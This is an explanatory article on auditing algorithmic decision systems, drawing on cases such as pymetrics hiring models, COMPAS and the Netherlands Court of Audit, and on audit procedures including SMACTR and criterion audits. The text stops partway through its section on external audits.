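# Auditing algorithmic decision-making systems: principles, methods, auditors and laws

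## What is an audit of an algorithmic decision system?

An algorithmic decision system is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to make a decision about a person or help a human make it. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, banks to judge borrowers, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Welfare offices and hospitals use them too. An audit is an independent check of such a system against stated expectations, intended to hold someone accountable for what the system does.

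An algorithmic decision system usually includes more than code. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of published audits, uses "algorithmic system" to mean any combination of people and technology influenced by at least one algorithm, even if a person makes the final decision. Hiring software is a good example of such a combination.

### How a hiring tool reaches a decision

Between December 2018 and December 2022, the company pymetrics screened job applicants for 156 employers in industries from finance to warehousing. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to describe how the screening worked.

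An applicant went to the pymetrics website and played 12 or 16 short online games. The games measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks, and the platform turned each person's play into a long list of numbers. It reused those numbers if the same person applied for another job screened by pymetrics within 330 days.

A model then compared the applicant with people already in the job. To build it, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as positive examples. The model calculated a score between 0 and 1 from a new applicant's game results. A score above 0.5 became "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend". About 42% of applications were labelled "do not recommend".

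The employer decided what happened next. The average position drew 2,404 applications, far too many to read by hand, so an applicant without a recommendation was unlikely to be considered further. Some employers preferred a red, yellow and green display, or five tiers, to the two labels. An auditee is the organisation whose system an auditor examines, whether it built the system or only uses it, so both pymetrics and the employer could be the auditee.

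### What an auditor can examine

An audit can examine the data used to build a system. If the 50 employees whose gameplay is used to train a model come mostly from one background, the model may learn habits of play that are associated with that background but unrelated to the job. Missing data can also limit an audit, because an auditor cannot compare racial groups among people whose race nobody recorded. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics records stated no race, and employers decided whether pymetrics could collect such information at all. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 341 academic papers along with the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and treats data audits as a separate type. Many of these audits examine public datasets, because companies seldom disclose the data they used to train their products.

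An auditor can examine a model by feeding it inputs and studying its outputs. This is easier with the pymetrics hiring models than with a human interviewer, because the models always give the same score to the same game results. Bommasani and colleagues could therefore rerun them to work out the outcome each applicant would have received from every position on the platform, including those the person never applied for.

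Testing the model alone leaves out the people who use it. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, describe a dispute over Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to police mugshots in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored its advice that, in public safety work, users should accept only matches with 99% confidence. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default setting of 80%, and that real users would probably do the same. Vecchione and colleagues want audits to cover actual conditions of use, from the input to the final human decision. Their argument is especially strong for hiring. They cite an analysis of more than 100 experiments on racial discrimination in recruitment. Only 13 of these followed applicants as far as a job offer, although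 substantial further discrimination occurred after the invitation to interview.

Auditors do not always test a system together with the people who use it. US forensic laboratories, for example, use software to compare DNA samples. An analyst must first estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and this estimate strongly affects the result. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studied five audit reports on such software. The relevant standard envisages tests of the software together with its users, but the audits mostly measured the software by itself.

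The remaining target is the organisation's controls, such as who approves a new model, what records staff keep and what happens after a complaint. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, calls this process-oriented auditing, as opposed to technology-oriented auditing of the system's own properties, and observes that specialists in the two seldom talk to each other. They have reason to, because a company with good paperwork can still have a bad model, and testing today's model doesn't show how carefully the company will check its replacement.

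### The definition of an audit

Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability.

Independence means that the assessors work separately from the team that engineered the system. They may still work for the same company, so the definition includes first-party audits (by the organisation itself), second-party audits (by a contractor it hires) and third-party audits (by an outsider with no contract with it). Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, are stricter. In the external audits they propose, the auditor must either have no contract with the auditee or, if the auditee pays, work under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. They all have ties to an audit firm, BABL AI, so they are writing about their own industry.

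The target of an audit has to be specific and real, so a paper that tests the fairness of a toy model trained for the purpose is not an audit. Birhane and colleagues accept a substitute when auditors cannot access the real product. For example, one audit of Proctorio, a program that monitors students during online exams, tested the open-source software on which the company had built it.

Expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which a group's success rate is a warning sign if it falls below 80% of the most successful group's. The auditor judges the target against requirements called audit criteria. Lam and colleagues ask that each criterion allow an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. "The games should be fair" does not meet this standard. A criterion that could meet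 it is "For every position, the model recommends applicants of each racial group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most recommended group", but only if enough applicants have stated their race.

Accountability is the hardest part to define precisely. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, explains it as a relation between an agent and a forum, such as a regulator, a manager or an electorate. The forum must be able to demand information from the agent, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun's historical example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 gave 25 elected barons the right to confront the king of England over a breach and to use force if he offered no redress. Jin and colleagues, who adopt the definition by Birhane and colleagues, add that an audit continues after the measurements, because the organisation must then face consequences or act on the findings. The definition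 itself requires only that an audit aim at accountability. This aim may be implicit, so a reader must sometimes guess what change a study was meant to bring about.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an audit. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, call that investigation an audit. Lam and colleagues would not, at least in the conventional sense of the word, because they reserve it for examiners with formal access to the system. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use the term more broadly to include risk assessments before launch and ongoing monitoring. Because usage varies, an applicant who hears that a company's hiring tool "passed an audit" learns very little until she knows who checked which part of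 it, and against what criteria.

### Tests, assessments, monitoring and certificates

Engineers who measure the accuracy of their own model before release are running a performance test. An audit is often based mainly on the same calculations, but someone outside the engineering team does or checks them, and the auditee is accountable for the result.

An impact assessment is a more open-ended inquiry into what harm a system might do and to whom. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that such assessments mostly take place early in a system's development, when they can still influence its design, and often cover its effects on society as well as the software. Lam and colleagues distinguish impact assessments from audits mainly by their output. An impact assessment may produce a ranked list of risks, whereas the audits they have in mind produce a verdict, such as pass or fail, that others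 can act on. Timing is a less reliable way to tell them apart, since *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes one kind of impact assessment that precedes launch and another that studies a system's effects on people afterwards.

Continuous monitoring is the routine observation of a system in use, typically by the organisation that runs it. For example, an employer might plot each month's recommendation rates for men and women. Cen and Alur would count this as auditing. Under the narrower definition, the monitoring becomes part of an audit only when someone independent uses the plots as evidence and judges them against criteria.

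A successful audit may lead to a certificate, which records that a specific version of a system met specific criteria on a specific date. The certificate can be no more informative than the audit it is based on.

### Accountants and housing testers

Algorithm auditing has two main origins, which have little in common. The older is financial auditing. "Audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, and medieval auditors checked the honesty of people who handled money. Mökander dates the modern history to 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Shareholders could not watch the managers of a large firm, so they relied on auditors to inspect the books. From the 1980s, auditors also examined how firms managed their risks, an approach close to the audits of organisational controls described above.

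Accountants also had to deal with opaque computer systems early. According to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), when firms automated their bookkeeping in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer". Companies did not build controls more thoroughly into their accounting systems until the 1970s, after a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new US law against corrupt practices. Auditors then had to examine those systems directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which draws lessons from financial auditing for checking AI developers, cites the Enron and Wirecard scandals as evidence that dependence on a few large clients can distort an auditor's incentives.

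Algorithm audits also grew out of the civil rights movement. In the 1940s and 1950s, before US law protected civil rights, civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of discrimination, hoping to persuade people to change. Yinger's *Closed Doors, Opportunities Lost* describes a simple test that fair-housing groups later developed. When a black or Hispanic person complained of a refusal, the group sent a comparable white person to ask about the same house or flat. If the agent offered it to the white visitor, the group had strong evidence of discrimination. By the early 1970s, many groups were taking such evidence to court.

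Researchers then used the test to measure how common discrimination was. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had about 300 black and 300 white people answer newspaper advertisements for housing in 40 metropolitan areas. They worked in pairs of one black and one white person of the same sex, matched as closely as possible on age, appearance, income and family size. Each visited the agent separately and wrote down what happened. The department called these paired visits audits. Wienk, Reid and colleagues (1979) used 3,264 of them in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* to estimate the rate of discrimination over the availability of housing, which was 27% in the rental market and 15% in sales. At the rental rate, a black person who visited four agents had a 72% chance of meeting discrimination at least once.

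Researchers can apply the same idea by post. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with invented résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names.

Audits of algorithms have inherited the purposes of both financial auditing and activist research. Mökander sees a deep tension between these traditions, since professional auditors aim to reassure and activist researchers aim to expose injustice. The traditions also differ in method. An accountant usually has a contract and the client's cooperation, while a housing tester depends on the agent not knowing that a test is under way.

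### Why people turned to audits

Disclosure once seemed a sufficient remedy for a biased computer system. American Airlines launched the SABRE reservation system in 1960, and travel agents across the country came to use it to book flights on most airlines. Employees noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and the company adjusted the ranking to favour its own flights. Its president told the US Congress that the company had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 regulators required the operators of every airline reservation system to disclose its ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

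In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) tell this story but doubt that the same remedy would work on internet platforms. Companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets, and publication would help spammers as well as researchers. Even a complete copy of the code might not show whether a program discriminates by race, because it will not contain a line ordering the computer to do so, and what the program does depends on the data it processes. The discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. Some of them made progress by feeding data into the code and watching the results.

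That is close to what the housing testers did, and Sandvig and colleagues proposed adapting the testers' method to software. (They credit government economists of the 1970s with inventing it, but by Yinger's account the fair-housing groups came first.) A housing survey estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. An audit of a dominant search engine instead examines one company, which is likely to resist.

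The pymetrics models pose the same difficulty as the platforms. The games contain no overt information about race, so someone reading a model would find no mention of it. Comparing the recommendations that different groups receive is a more direct way to learn how the model treats them. Verma and colleagues therefore distinguish auditability, which is whether a system can be independently evaluated, from transparency and explainability. Both of these help an auditor, but an auditor can also evaluate a model that nobody can explain, as long as the organisation has kept its data and logs and lets the auditor examine them.

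## Who carries out audits, and who pays for them?

An auditor may be an organisation's employee, its contractor or an outsider. This relationship largely determines how much of the organisation's data she can examine, and usually determines who pays her and who decides whether to make her findings public.

### Employees, contractors and outsiders

First-party auditors generally have the most access because they are employees of the organisation they audit. In a survey of people who work on audits, reported in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), no first-party auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed. Their employer also pays their salaries and controls publication of their findings. Verma and colleagues note that most AI audits are internal, so the public does not always know about them. One exception became news in 2018, when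 Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

A company may keep its own (first-party) auditors from looking for problems it would rather not know about. The head of internal audit at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that companies avoid investigating their data because they would then have to fix what they found. Other interviewees described lawyers who discouraged audits, reasoning that a company can more easily deny knowing about discrimination it has never measured.

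The auditee pays second-party auditors and can restrict what they publish, but the contract does not guarantee them good access. In the survey, 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors lacked necessary data or technical access. The survey included only 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, so the difference between them means little, but both rates are far above the 0% reported by internal auditors.

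Two audits of hiring software show how much an audit depends on the client. HireVue hired the firm ORCAA to audit its candidate-screening service. ORCAA assessed HireVue's documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. HireVue then let people read the report only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results. Its competitor pymetrics hired the academics Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published their full methods and results. However, pymetrics had funded the study and several pymetrics employees were co-authors, so many researchers signed an open letter criticising the company for marketing it as a "third-party audit". A contractor with good access and permission to publish can still miss problems outside the scope of the contract.

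Third-party auditors get their money from their own employers, grants or taxpayers, and they can usually publish what they find. Half of the third-party auditors in the survey said they always disclosed their results. But they have difficulty getting evidence. A journalist who automatically collects data from websites told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the biggest barrier was probably legal, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might make it a crime to break a site's terms of service. A federal court has ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the act, but the journalist said that courts were divided and the threat remained. Outsiders also overlook systems they have never heard of, and the same journalist thought that algorithms do the most harm where they are least visible.

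### Who the auditors are

Many large technology companies have had internal audit teams. Such teams can do a lot, but companies can easily disband them. After users noticed bias in the algorithm that cropped their pictures, Twitter's team published the code in 2021 and offered cash prizes to outsiders who could demonstrate bias or potential harm. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reports that Twitter dissolved the team after Elon Musk took over the company, and that Microsoft laid off its entire AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

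Specialist firms such as ORCAA sell audits as their main business. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked respondents to name the best auditors, ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, received the most mentions, with nine. According to the AI Now Institute, O'Neil has said she would never audit Facebook, because the harms are too diffuse for any simple template.

The four largest accounting firms have also entered the algorithm auditing business. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) lists their products, including PwC's Responsible AI Toolkit and Deloitte's Trustworthy AI Framework. Deloitte has also partnered with the start-up Chatterbox Labs to learn more about how clients' models behave. The big firms have been selective about which audits they do. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have certain hiring software audited every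 year. *Auditing Work* (2024), which is based on interviews with 16 people involved with the law, reports that management consultancies offering audits under other laws were not doing them under this one at the time of the interviews.

Academics have carried out some of the best-known third-party audits. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis systems on a diverse set of faces and found severe biases in accuracy. But much academic work on auditing doesn't include an actual audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents about audits of how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. Nearly two-thirds conceptualised or proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one.

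Journalists can audit a system without being hired by its owner. ProPublica investigated COMPAS and found that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than it wrongly flagged white defendants. Civil-society groups do similar work. The ACLU, for example, tested Amazon's face recognition product. Researchers at its New York branch have also collected the bias audits that employers post on their websites, because New York City's law does not require a central register.

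Data-protection regulators have powers that journalists and campaigners lack. In 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office announced a fine of more than £7.5 million against Clearview AI, which runs a facial recognition database, and ordered it to delete UK data. The AI Now Institute contrasts such inspections, which check whether a company has broken a clearly stated rule, with the broad audits that companies commission. Regulators also investigate other parts of the state. Dutch News reported in *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) that the Dutch data-protection authority's annual report for 2023 had warned that government agencies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminate. Specialised inspectors from the justice ministry also examined the Dutch probation service's tools for predicting reoffending, and Dutch News covered their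 findings in *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

### The Netherlands Court of Audit

State audit offices check how governments spend money and carry out policy, and some now also examine algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit has one of the longer records of auditing algorithms. It sends its reports to parliament and publishes them, so the audited agency cannot keep the findings secret. The New York State Comptroller has audited how New York City enforces Local Law 144.

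The Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the court developed its own audit criteria in 2021, in consultation with many government organisations. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it chose nine algorithms in use, looking for high risk, large effects on citizens and businesses, and a mix of types and policy areas. Some only supported officials, for instance by sending traffic fines to the right address, while others made part of the decision, such as whether an applicant should get housing benefit.

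Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements, according to the court's announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). One decides whether a person is medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to number plates, and the third checks the regularity of benefit payments. The court looked for risky systems, so this result is not an estimate of how many government algorithms would pass.

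Many of the failures were in ordinary management. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecast where and when incidents were likely.

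The minister responsible for digital government promised immediate action, but the court called the response of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. It also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, and its staff then had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

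The court now examines three algorithms a year as part of its annual audit of the ministries, according to a 2025 letter to parliament from the Dutch interior ministry. To find out how many systems there are, it asked 70 government organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). They reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, far more than the court can examine at three a year. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems, and only 5% appeared in the government's public algorithm register.

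In *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its May 2026 report on the justice ministry, the court audited iTrechter, a system the Dutch police use to compare vehicles passing roadside cameras with profiles of suspicious cars. Officers then decide whether to stop a car. The court checked how well the police controlled 48 risks, from data quality to backups, and found that they controlled most of them fully or partly. For example, a public prosecutor reviews each profile, and no profile can stay in use for more than a year. But the police had never carried out the data-protection impact assessment that the law requires.

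When members of parliament asked for more detail, the court replied in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that for about half the profiles it examined, the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data. They had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages one group. Four years earlier, the court had criticised the police for not checking a different system for bias.

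### What auditors do and what obstructs them

The survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues was part of a wider attempt to map the field. They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved to some degree in algorithmic audits, interviewed leading figures in 10 sessions, and sent a survey to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, only 56 had taken part in an audit. The others included researchers, advocates and a few regulators. The project also produced six policy recommendations.

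Of the 46 auditors who described what they assess, 78% checked accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness, and the same share checked the quality of the training data. About half looked at the company's engineering process or at whether people had a way to report harm and appeal decisions. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. Two auditors could therefore examine the same system in quite different ways, which would make their reports hard for a client to compare.

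Most auditors (82%) agreed in principle with publishing results or at least some documentation. But when the researchers asked 43 of the auditors for a link, only seven provided one to any documentation and only four to actual results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from doing so. This secrecy makes it harder for auditors to learn from each other. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit of the Dutch student finance agency in detail, partly to build public knowledge of good practice.

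The two obstacles the auditors ranked highest were organisations that did not want an audit and the cost of doing one. Of 43 auditors, 28 said they needed a commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time but did not get one. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

These are the auditors' own accounts of their work. Of the 152 respondents, 90 were in the United States, but the researchers worked in English and did not systematically look for auditors elsewhere. The geographical imbalance may still be real. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) points out that the founding leaders of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors all come from the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Canada.

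Newer counts cover different things, so they are not an exact measure of the field's growth. Kun describes a 2024 study in which Ojewale and co-authors interviewed experts and reviewed 435 auditing tools. In the UK, a 2023 government study identified 17 firms specialising in AI assurance, a broader category that includes audits. The government's next count, published in November 2024, found 84.

### What auditors sell

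The simplest product is a one-off report, such as ORCAA's on HireVue. A law like New York's creates repeat business, because the employer needs a new audit every year. *Auditing Work* found four kinds of service related to that law. Some interviewees prepared clients for an audit, for example by organising their data. Others calculated the figures and wrote the report, advised clients on how to reduce bias, or certified that someone else had done an audit properly. Many interviewees provided several of these services.

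Two interviewees said wider consulting earned them more than helping companies with an audit. They offered training in AI ethics and help with managing data, and preferred not to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should not give advice. Others saw no conflict in advising the companies they audited. Law firms sold legal advice with the audit. US law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the same client.

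Some auditors also earn money between audits by selling software. At least one of the New York interviewees offered clients an online platform for managing their AI systems, and EY markets its Trusted AI tool as a platform that helps design teams quantify risks. Other start-ups continuously monitor clients' models and look for the causes of failures.

Certificates and training make up a smaller part of the business. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets and verifies whether a system performs as intended. Auditors can also buy qualifications. BABL AI, the audit firm to which Lam and colleagues have ties, runs a certification programme, which *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cites. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) concludes that the quality of existing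 auditor certifications is hard to judge, and that no organisation accredited by the UK's national accreditation service issues one.

### Prices and the size of the market

There appears to be no official or scholarly estimate of what an audit of an algorithmic decision system costs. A single price would be hard to interpret anyway, because a table of selection rates and a months-long inspection of a company can both be called an audit. According to the DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, providers told the UK's digital regulators that the industry needed clearer definitions.

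Estimates of the whole market cover much more than audits. The most detailed official one is in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It covers "AI assurance", meaning products and services that measure, evaluate or communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. These include consulting, training and technical tools, for AI of every kind.

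| Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 524 firms, £1.01 billion | All firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, including AI developers; gross value added | DSIT |
| 84 firms, £0.36 billion | UK-based firms with AI assurance as part of their core business; gross value added | DSIT |
| £6.53 billion by 2035 | The UK market if it keeps growing as it did over the previous five years | DSIT |
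| £18.8 billion by 2035 | The UK market if barriers to the adoption of AI come down; gross value added | UK government |
| $1.63 billion in 2023, $276 billion by 2030 | The world market, according to a private market study | *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* |

Gross value added is the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it, which makes it smaller than the firm's sales. Even so, the UK figure of £1.01 billion (roughly $1.3 billion) is about four-fifths of the private estimate for the whole world a year earlier, so the two studies almost certainly measured different things.

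The number of firms is also a poor guide to the number of auditors. The 524 firms include 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that use AI and do assurance in-house. The figures exclude universities and non-profit organisations, which conduct many third-party audits. The UK government's 2025 roadmap describes third-party providers as a relatively small part of the market.

The roadmap repeats the £1.01 billion figure for 2024 and gives no newer measurement of the market's current size. The trade association techUK also repeats the figure, in rounded form, in its June 2026 statement, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The roadmap's projection for 2035 is nearly three times the one in DSIT's report, but it assumes that people will adopt AI more widely.

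### When the vendor buys the audit

Employers usually buy hiring software from a vendor, and either can commission an audit. New York City's Local Law 144 makes the employer that uses the tool responsible for having it audited, but the city's guidance allows vendors to commission audits too. *Auditing Work* found that vendors or developers had published five of the first 19 audits it could locate.

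An employer that buys an audit can learn how the tool treated its own applicants, but the vendor often holds the data. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the records. Others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. If the audit reveals a disparity, the employer can stop using the tool or rely on it less, but to get the model changed, it has to persuade the vendor.

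A vendor can give its auditor the data and then correct the model, which could help applicants at every company that uses it. But the vendor also has a reason to want a good result, because it can show the report to potential customers. The result may also not apply to a particular employer, since models can differ from job to job, as the pymetrics models did. Even two employers with an identical model may use it differently, if one rejects everybody below a certain score and the other gives the score little weight.

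New York's rules let an employer use an audit based on data pooled from several of the vendor's customers, as long as the employer contributes its own data. This helps small employers with few applicants, but an average across many companies can look fair even if one of them selects far fewer women than men.

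## What principles have been proposed, and how does an audit proceed?

Averaging across employers is one of many choices that can determine the result of an audit before anyone calculates a figure. Researchers, auditors and professional bodies have proposed principles to limit such choices. They largely agree that an independent auditor should judge the system against clear criteria and have enough access to do so. People outside the company should learn the result, people affected by the system should have a say, and the company should have to act on the findings. The proposals differ mainly over how far to take each principle. Some researchers have also written step-by-step procedures, since an auditor can't work out from principles alone where to begin.

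### Six recommendations to lawmakers

The survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?* led its authors to six policy recommendations:

1. Require both the owners and the operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards.
2. Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
3. Require disclosure of the main findings, so that other experts can review them.
4. Take account of harm that has actually happened, with a standard way to report incidents and respond to them.
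5. Directly involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm.
6. Evaluate auditors formally, and consider accrediting them.

The first four had broad support. Of the 152 respondents, 95% wanted the law to require audits, 53% for high-stakes systems only and 42% for all AI systems. The phrase "owners and operators" is meant to address a common dispute, in which the vendor blames the client for misusing a tool and the client blames the vendor for a faulty model. Most respondents (86%) held both responsible. Notification ranked second among 13 possible regulations, after compulsory audits. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to ask about its score or challenge the decision.

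Respondents agreed less about how much to disclose. About two-fifths wanted the law to require publication of an audit's full code, methods and results, and about as many wanted only the key figures. Full publication lets others check the work, but it could reveal details of the system to competitors or to people who want to cheat it. Cathy O'Neil said she could not insist on disclosure herself, because clients wouldn't hire her. A legal duty would solve this problem, since clients could no longer avoid disclosure by choosing another auditor. The law could require every report to be published, as food safety inspections are, or to be kept in a database where vetted people can request it, as airline safety audits are.

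Respondents also split, 47% to 53%, over whether the law should define exactly what an audit contains. Liz O'Sullivan, who headed the audit firm Parity, worried that requiring an "audit" without defining it would attract disingenuous businesses. O'Neil worried that a legal definition would be too narrow.

Current practice falls far short of the fifth recommendation. Only 41% of auditors called the involvement of people at risk critical to their work, and only two linked to documents showing they had done it. One internal auditor had attended many workshops of this kind but had never seen the results affect a model's code or data. Accreditation had little support, and 75 respondents ranked it last among the regulatory priorities. The survey paper acknowledges that accreditation could exclude journalists and community groups, who often have the strongest motive to expose a harmful system.

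### What other kinds of audit suggest

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, including those for organic food, children's products, nursing homes and company accounts, and reviewed research on what makes such audits effective. They concluded that calling something an "audit" guarantees very little. An external audit may work no differently from an internal one if the company chooses and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor may see and has few duties after the audit.

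Several of their proposals match the six recommendations. They want precise standards, and would ask about a specific legal duty instead of asking "Is there bias?" They also want a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help regulators decide what to audit. Complaints about US nursing homes, for instance, predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about the condition of their streets, so a regulator who relied on complaints alone could miss harm to these residents.

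As a compromise on disclosure, Raji and colleagues propose that auditors register every report and that the public, or at least vetted applicants, be able to read a summary. One of their models is the US regulator of audit firms, which gives firms a reason to correct the defects it finds by keeping them private if they are fixed within 12 months. They are less sympathetic to trade secrecy as a reason to refuse auditors access, because all 13 schemes gave auditors some way to see confidential information.

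The two papers differ more over institutions. Raji and colleagues want a board to oversee auditors, and they see benefits in having a regulator choose the auditor or a central fund pay the fee. *Radical Proposal*, a summary of Raji's plan by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), also proposes that the board certify auditors. The survey's respondents preferred several specialised regulators to one central body. Raji and colleagues would let affected people report harm and would open audits to public interest groups, whereas *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends involving affected people in the audit itself.

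Agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Inioluwa Deborah Raji helped write both. The research from other fields doesn't depend on her views, but Raji and colleagues admit that their selection of it is incomplete. They also considered each feature of an audit separately, although better access, for example, may achieve little if the auditor is not independent.

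Accountants have a general standard, ISAE 3000, for checking things other than past financial statements, and it can apply to algorithms. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued it, and it is still in force in 2026. Lam and colleagues summarise it as requiring criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The standard is more specific about criteria than either set of proposals, but none of these five qualities requires an auditor to hear from rejected applicants or an employer to repair its tool.

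### An internal audit before launch

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* describes a procedure that a company's own staff can follow before they launch a product. SMACTR is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. An artefact here is a document about the system or its development. The paper illustrates the procedure with two imaginary projects, but a hiring tool works equally well as an example. Suppose a vendor is developing one like the game-based pymetrics tool and has publicly promised that its products will be fair and safe.

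**Scoping.** The auditors establish what the tool is for and which principles it should meet. The product team gives them its requirements document. The auditors do little or no testing at this stage, but they write a social impact assessment, which describes whom the tool could harm and how badly. A varied group that includes independent experts and members of marginalised groups then uses the assessment in an ethical review. For the hiring tool, the reviewers might point out that a game rewarding quick reactions could lead to the rejection of a disabled applicant who would do the job well.

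**Mapping.** The auditors map the people involved in development and interview engineers and managers about undocumented decisions. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method in aerospace engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For the hiring tool, one entry might be that the model rejects suitable applicants because the employer chose positive examples from employees who were very similar to each other.

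**Artefact collection.** Using a checklist, the auditors gather the development records and ask the engineers to write any that are missing. Two especially useful records are the datasheet, which explains how a dataset was collected and what it is suitable for, and the model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. For the hiring tool, the auditors could use the datasheet to check how many applicants had stated their race, and then judge how far to trust a racial comparison on the model card.

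**Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed. They might feed the hiring model the results of careful but slow players, or vary the measurements that correlate with age. They record the results and produce a risk chart, which grades each risk as high, medium or low by its likelihood and severity.

**Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan with the engineers to reduce the risks. The vendor might add an untimed version of a game, or ask employers for a more varied set of employees. The auditors then write a summary report and compile a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, which collects the documents needed to reconstruct the important decisions. Managers can launch the product, delay it or abandon it. In the paper's examples, the company could launch a photo booth that detects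 smiles after retraining and some design changes, but might cancel a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

The great advantage of SMACTR is that engineers can correct a fault before it causes anyone to lose a job. Its criteria are less satisfactory, because in the absence of better standards the auditors use the company's own principles, and critics have called such principles vague. The paper leaves it to future standards to settle how similar a model's performance must be for different groups.

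The two imaginary projects also don't show that real managers would listen. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 23 of 43 auditors said they needed the power to require changes before launch but did not have it.

### An external audit with a verdict

Lam and colleagues designed the criterion audit for outsiders who have to reach a verdict. They modelled it on financial auditing, and their firm sells such audits to companies that must comply with New York City's Local Law 144. Of their 14 criteria for a hiring tool, eight concern disparities between groups of applicants, three concern the company's governance and three concern its assessment of risks. The law explicitly requires only an analysis of disparities. Lam and colleagues added the rest because they think an auditor cannot rely on a company's figures without knowing how the company chose and supervised them.

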